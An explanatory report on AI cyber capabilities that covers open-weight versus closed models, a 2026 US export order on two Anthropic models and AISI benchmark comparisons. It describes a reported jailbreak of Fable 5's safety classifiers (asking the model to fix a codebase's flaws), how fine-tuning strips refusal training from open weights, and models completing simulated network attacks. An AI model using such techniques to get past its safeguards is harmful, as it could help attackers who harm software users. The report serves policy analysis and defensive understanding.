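# Would restricting advanced AI models help cyber defence, and can smaller models with tools close the gap?

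## What are open-weight models, export controls and AI vulnerability research?

AI vulnerability research is the use of AI models to find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, for example, to read private data or run commands on someone else's computer. For decades, specialists found these flaws by reading code and sorting through the output of automated tools. AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them plan and act, can now do much of this work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, concluded that by October 2025 agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

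Attackers can use the same ability, and in 2026 governments and companies began to limit who could have the strongest models. How well a limit works depends on where the model's weights are. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer, and users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and in its tests the models most capable at cyber tasks have always been closed. Frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given date, are therefore mostly closed in this field.

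Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can alter a model but not rebuild it from scratch.

### One bug, from discovery to repair

Suppose that a free software library for decoding photographs contains a mistake. To calculate how much memory an image needs, the library reads the width and height from the file, then multiplies them together and by four, the number of bytes per pixel. It stores the result in a 32-bit number, which has a maximum of 4,294,967,295 and starts again from zero after that. An image 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 pixels high needs 4,295,229,440 bytes, but the stored result is 262,144. The library reserves only that many bytes, then copies in the whole image, overwriting whatever is stored next to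 the reserved memory.

Someone first has to choose which software to examine. An image decoder is an attractive target because it handles files from strangers and is built into many other programs. Attackers and defenders both make this choice, but an attacker may need only one flaw in one product, while a maintainer has to look after all of the code. Lbath and colleagues reserve the top of their six-level autonomy scale for systems that pick their own targets. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI did this when, without human direction, they exploited previously unknown flaws in outside companies' systems.

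The next step is detection, in which a person, a tool or a model notices that the multiplication can overflow. Static analysis examines code without running it. A fuzzer runs the program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. Both produce many false alarms and need someone to specify what counts as a fault. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) identifies writing those rules and checks as a persistent bottleneck, since some vulnerabilities cannot be reduced to a rule. Agents can instead read the code and guess where a flaw might be.

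The guess may be wrong, for example if another part of the library rejects any picture wider than 20,000 pixels before the multiplication happens. To confirm the flaw, the researcher builds a proof of concept, in this case a small malformed picture that makes the program crash. This can be the slow part, because some flaws appear only in a particular environment or after a particular series of steps. Detection and confirmation are equally useful to attackers and defenders.

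An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should not allow. To turn this bug from a crash into a break-in, an attacker would choose pixel values so that the overflowing bytes replace an address that determines which instructions the program runs next. Attackers need exploits, but defenders also write them to show that a flaw is serious or to test whether a fix works.

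The maintainer then writes a patch. Doing the calculation in 64 bits would work, but blocking the one malformed picture would leave the flaw in place, as would a correction that missed the same multiplication in the code that makes thumbnails. Incomplete fixes are fairly common. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. They class patching as primarily defensive, but consider checking patches, like discovery and confirmation, useful to both sides. An attacker who can recognise an incomplete fix has a head start on the next exploit.

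Only defenders have to complete the last stage, deployment, and it is slow. A flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker learns of it, and during that time no fix exists. The finder usually tells the maintainer privately and waits, commonly for 90 days, before publishing the details. A disclosed vulnerability receives a public identifier called a CVE. Fixes to open-source software often appear in the public code before users get them as an update. During this patch gap, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Even after an update is released, companies can take more than six months to get a patch for software on staff computers onto 90% of machines, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected.

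The 90-day custom is based on the assumption that nobody else will find the bug in the meantime. According to one estimate in the same survey, other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. That figure comes from a period when discoveries were scarce, and it would be too low if AI models made bugs much easier to find.

### What a developer keeps after release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access that developers can choose from when releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open. Each involves a trade-off between concentrating power and reducing risk. Four forms of access matter most for cyber work, and they leave the developer with very different powers.

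| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | All use | Everything | Everything |
| Trusted access | Vetted users, such as software maintainers and security teams | Most use, tied to known users | Permissions for each user, and the model itself | One user's access, or the whole programme |
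| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers that pass through the service | Safeguards and the model, for everyone at once | Accounts, or the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing on private machines | Later versions only | No copy that someone has already downloaded |

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that a developer uses to prevent misuse. They cause problems in security work because a legitimate request and a criminal one can be worded identically. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI therefore judges the user as well as the request, treating risk as dependent on who is asking, what evidence of trust they offer and how much access they have. Users who pass an identity check meet fewer refusals. OpenAI also warned that it may limit access where it cannot see how its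 models are used, for instance when a customer's contract bars it from retaining data or when requests arrive through another company's platform.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the level of access changes what a model will do. Asked for a working exploit of a vulnerability that already had a CVE, the default GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable test server and instructions, but would not run the exploit against a live system. That required GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stricter verification. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A comparison of what two groups of users can do with a model may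 therefore reflect permissions more than ability.

Almost none of these safeguards work once a developer publishes a model's weights. Monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt the model to a new task.

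Open-weight models give users control that the developer would otherwise keep. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own machines and examine confidential code without sending any of it to a provider. It can also adapt the model to its own software, and no company can alter or retire the team's copy halfway through the work. For a restriction on open weights to be worthwhile, its benefits would have to outweigh the loss of these advantages to defenders.

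### Export licences and the foreign colleague

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology to foreign persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the main rules for items with both civilian and military uses. An item covered by these rules needs a licence only if a further provision requires one, for example because of the item's destination or intended use. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private notice, known as an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling semiconductor shipments to China.

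Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the rules call a deemed export. For example, if a Californian company lets a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa study its controlled source code, in law it has exported the code to Canada, even though nothing has crossed a border. The company needs a licence if the rules require one for sending that code to Canada. The reasoning is that people take knowledge home with them, which a rule covering only parcels and files would miss. The definition of a release in BIS's *Part 734* therefore covers conversation and visual inspection that reveal the technology. The deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

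Export controls fit AI models awkwardly. They don't cover most software that its owner has made public without limits on passing it on, and open weights look much like such software. Users of a hosted model send questions and receive answers without ever seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over weights is probably a release of technology, but finds it a considerable stretch to treat a chat with the model in the same way.

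### Barring users, delaying release, banning publication

"Restricting" a model can mean at least three policies, and each affects defenders differently.

A ban on foreign users of a hosted model restricts access by nationality and doesn't affect where the weights are kept. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed such a ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and that it covered even the company's foreign employees. Keeping the weights secret would not achieve the same end, because foreign users can still use a model's abilities through its public interface, as another Just Security article notes. But nationality is a crude guide to intent, since the ban shuts out a foreign maintainer of widely used software while a domestic criminal faces only the ordinary safeguards.

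A developer can delay a model's general release and temporarily limit access to people in certain roles. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair software before similar abilities spread. Governments can also ask for early access. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before any other trusted partner receives them.

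A ban on publishing weights restricts the model file rather than any class of user, so foreigners and the general public could still use the model through a service the developer monitors. The ban has to come before release because published copies cannot be recalled. China has considered a measure of this kind. According to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models, and the options went as far as barring public release. By late July, Uren (2026) judged in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models.

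### Harness, recall and precision

A model on its own turns text into more text. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, context and checks. For the photograph library, a harness might let the model open source files, run a static-analysis tool, compile the code and run it on a malformed picture to see whether it crashes. The choice of harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the test did not control for computing effort.

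Recall is the share of known vulnerabilities that a system finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are real. If a program contains 20 known flaws and a system files 30 reports, of which 12 are correct and distinct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 40%. Researchers can measure recall only when they already know which flaws a program contains, so Lbath and colleagues grade systems on real software by precision. Low precision wastes maintainers' time, because they must read every report. In the survey, the share of reports confirmed as real ranges from about 5% for curl, a common data-transfer tool, in 2025 to 97% for wolfSSL, an encryption library.

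### How the two questions meet

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* connects this report's two questions by asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. If a small open-weight model in a good harness can find and exploit the same flaws as a frontier model, restricting the frontier model withholds little from attackers or excluded defenders, since both can use the smaller one. If the gap between the models stays wide, the restriction withholds something valuable from both groups, and the result depends on what the vetted defenders repair before others catch up. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which argues against the June order, concedes that an export control can add friction and provide time.

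The gap between smaller and frontier models may differ for attackers and defenders. An attacker can succeed with one confirmed flaw, so a model that misses many flaws may be good enough if it can also build the exploit. A defender who wants to clear a program of flaws has to find nearly all of them and patch them correctly. A smaller model with tools could therefore become useful for attack well before it could replace a frontier model in defence.

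## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the company's strongest safeguards to date. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department put both under export controls, which lasted less than three weeks. According to Rozenshtein, the United States had never before enforced export controls to govern access to an AI model.

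### From warning to shutdown

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructed the first day for Politico, largely from anonymous officials. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked for the company's feedback. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Over three calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards and argued that the bypass was narrow.

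The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence before Anthropic could transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no factual reason for the restriction.

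The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Americans lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Reddie (2026), these were major American companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

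### How far did the bypass go?

Fable 5's main protection against misuse in hacking is a set of classifiers, small AI systems that watch each exchange and block anything that looks dangerous. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers, while a universal one allows a whole class of harmful behaviour.

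Anthropic described the Amazon researchers' jailbreak as minor, consisting essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the results as a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's account of 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

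Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models. But Anthropic was testing its own defence, and it doesn't explain how much guidance it gave the weaker models, which matters because a model can reproduce a finding more easily when someone has pointed it at the right file.

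Administration officials gave Fox Business a far more serious account. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. That would be close to a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic maintains that nobody had found one.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's version, partly because Anthropic is the only side that has published any. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", but the government has not released it. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's findings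 would settle much of the dispute, but a letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) referred to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

To get the models back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, warn it faster about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

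It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can learn it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low for added ability. It might score high for ease, since it took little more than a request to fix some code.

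### The case for the order

The government could make much of its case from Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Anthropic also concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. If Anthropic is right, only the filters kept the public from using the most capable hacking model in existence. If a credible partner reports a hole in them two days after release, there is a good argument for shutting the model down before analysing the hole, because the company can switch a hosted model back on later but can't undo a break-in that happens in the meantime.

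David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior official for AI, defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reported the remark. People close to Anthropic dispute Sacks's account. They told Fox Business that the first call contained no technical details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

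In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave another reason on the day of the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is the most direct claim that restriction helps defence, because it means the order would give the government time for repairs. The claim would be stronger if the government had shown what it repaired. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he cited "appropriate safeguards" and "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

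The White House may have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported this in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a single unnamed source who could not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic said that officials had not raised the matter in their conversations about the order. The suspicion would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. The jailbreak does not explain this, because the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were those on Fable 5.

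Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order while the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, and Amodei had argued for such a power only days earlier, provided that it relied on outside assessment and included safeguards against arbitrary use. The disagreement was therefore more about what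 evidence the government should need to block a model than about whether it should have that power.

### The open letter

On 14 June, security professionals published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", calling on Lutnick and Cairncross to end the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort. SC Media counted more than 100 signers, and the total was nearly 150 two days after publication. The signers included security chiefs, researchers and executives at companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

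They mainly argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported their warning that it took a tool from defenders just as defenders were preparing for a wave of AI-assisted attacks. The argument holds for Mythos 5, whose users were vetted defenders. It is weaker for Fable 5, because the classifiers already blocked most security work and passed the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, which remained available throughout. A security team with only public access lost a strong general coding model, but not a specialised tool for finding vulnerabilities.

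The Glasswing partners may also have lost less than it appears. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), credits the programme with finding more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown, using what he says was the same model. But Mythos 5 was three days old when the order arrived, so the partners must have found nearly all of these with the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order did not affect access to its other models.

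The signers also argued that the weakness Amazon had found existed in other leading models, so attackers would lose little. Anthropic's tests support this for the particular flaws in Amazon's report, but not for the full abilities of Mythos 5. Cody cites AISI tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded more often. Attackers who can try repeatedly may not mind a low success rate, but the difference between the models is still real. Attackers lost something when Mythos 5 became unavailable if the officials were right that the bypass opened up everything it could do, but almost nothing if Anthropic was right.

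The other worry was about precedent. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had in effect decided "that American models can't do defensive security research". That overstates the order, which covered two models from one company and left GPT-5.5 alone. But developers had no published standard for judging whether their own models would be next, and later events partly supported this concern. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners at the government's request. The June executive order makes early government access voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

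The new classifier is further evidence for Stamos's argument. Amazon's technique was to ask for help with flawed code, as an honest maintainer also would. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When defenders regained access to Fable 5, it was therefore somewhat less useful to them than before.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

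Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve foreign military intelligence. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, permits interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Harvard Law Review finds the first an odd choice because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order excluded all foreign citizens except lawful US residents. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

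Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but how plausible depends on what the government was controlling. Model weights fit most easily under the law. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling only those would have affected only the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the safeguards.

The government might instead treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. Harvard Law Review argues that the order named two models but did not specify any kind of answer. The order also covered answers that did not yet exist, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

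Access to a running model is the hardest thing to classify as an export, but in practice that is what the order cut off. Regulators have not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export law from the transfer of technology to its use.

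The government's best reply may be distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If foreign users can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, giving them access begins to resemble a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer can run, even though an engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote. The comparison holds if copying a model is slow and difficult. It is weaker if distillation has become routine, and Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract abilities this way.

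In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the broader argument for the order, which is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That is a fair account of the law's purpose, but it doesn't settle whether Congress gave BIS power over a hosted service. Other statutes fit no better. For example, American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them bars controls on informational materials, which might include a chatbot's answers.

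On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The case might have resolved the question, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also challenged the procedure, putting twelve questions to Lutnick in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before an agency identifies an emerging technology for control. In July, Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review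 and said that a letter of this kind did not require one. His answer fits the military-intelligence regulation but is less convincing for the 2018 Act, on which Lutnick also relied.

### Allies without access

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was among the first foreign leaders to respond. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, repeats a report that Carney warned G7 leaders about the danger of relying on American models. His recorded remarks, made to journalists in Ireland before the summit, are milder. According to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he thought nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify".

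Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to explore whether selected "trusted partners" could deploy the most advanced models in Europe. Nothing conclusive came of it, and according to RUSI, the leaders and executives did not discuss the order itself.

Ferren objects mainly because of the order's effect on defence. Before June, the White House's strategy was to have American companies and agencies fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries obtained similar models, and he argues that the order wasted part of that limited time. He also thinks the United States should want its allies to have these tools. American military bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so a vulnerability in a Japanese utility can affect those bases too. Ferren supports some restrictions,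 such as tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and wants government and developers to decide together, and openly, when to withhold a capability.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, is more concerned with what excluded countries will do next. They learned from the shutdown that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen the push for home-grown models and to make open-weight models more attractive, even if they are some months behind. That could work against the controls' security aim, because users would move from a service whose developer can detect misuse and close accounts to models, many of them Chinese, that run on private machines.

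There is little evidence so far that the order caused such a move. The European Commission's plans for technological sovereignty and a British industry project to build a national frontier model were announced at about the same time as the order, but projects of that size take more than a few days to prepare. American exporters also have reason to be cautious. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer expected companies to plan for the sudden loss of an American AI supplier, though he said the order might be a one-off.

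### No count of attacks or patches

Neither side has given figures to support its view of the order's effects. The officials who defended it did not name an attack it prevented, and the security professionals who opposed it did not say how many repairs it delayed. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security, but infers this from the fact that GPT-5.5 remained available, not from any record of attacks.

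The effect would be difficult to measure in any case. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short to establish what normal use looked like. The shutdown also affected both Americans and foreigners, so it can't show what happens when a government excludes only foreigners. Most defenders switched to another capable model, so the episode tested the loss of the newest model rather than the loss of AI assistance. The most informative comparison would be between the flaws that Glasswing partners confirmed and fixed in the weeks before the order and those they fixed while it was in force, but even this would mostly measure the difference between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

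Nineteen days is also a short time in software maintenance. Patches reach users slowly, so even a sharp fall in new fixes that June would barely have changed how many machines were exposed when the models returned.

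## How far do open-weight models trail closed models in cyber ability?

The June export order made two closed models unavailable to nearly all their users for nineteen days. By November, anyone could download a Chinese model that performed about as well as one of them in British government tests of network attacks. The capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and the first open-weight model matching it, was about five months in this case. The lag limits how long restricting a closed model can keep an ability from outsiders, and is roughly how long vetted defenders can use that ability before everyone else.

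### From scores to months

Evaluators measure an open-weight model's lag by giving it and closed models the same tests, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the months between the two models' release dates.

For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On short security tasks set by AISI, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, so it trailed them by four months. On a long simulated attack, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

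The calculation is coarse because closed models are released at intervals, and a small difference in score can change which one counts as the match. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If it had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it and the lag would have exceeded eight months. An error of two points is quite possible, since Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

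### AISI's July 2026 study

In July 2026, AISI compared closed models with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out.

One part of the study used 70 tasks that each tested one skill, such as exploiting a vulnerability, attacking a web application, breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

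GLM-5.2 kept up with the best closed models of February at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. The expert level had only eight tasks, so the comparison there is weak evidence. But the open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

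The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing multi-step attacks. AISI published detailed results for "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed.

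GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Its average result matched that of the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber work even then. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long plan. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges.

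AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 on both tests, but DeepSeek V4-Pro must trail by more than seven months on The Last Ones. Attackers can choose which model to download, so the best open-weight model is the right one to measure when judging the risk of attacks.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

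The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro on a range about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. That would help if the model sometimes got past the difficult step by luck, but not if it stalled there every time.

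AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models had made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before that jump. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, the first time any model had finished it. It gives GPT-5.5 two successes in ten, whereas Cody counted one. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, which no model had done before.

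### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The next open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also seemed to trail the most capable models at developing exploits. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20 out of 41. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

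Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models that the US government had put under export control in June. The test used three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. The easiest, Doing Life, is a small company network where every machine runs antivirus software and weaker login methods are disabled (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Both models worked in the same harness, with a standard set of hacking tools and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it.

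*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life test network in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model broke into the third test network, Zero Energy.

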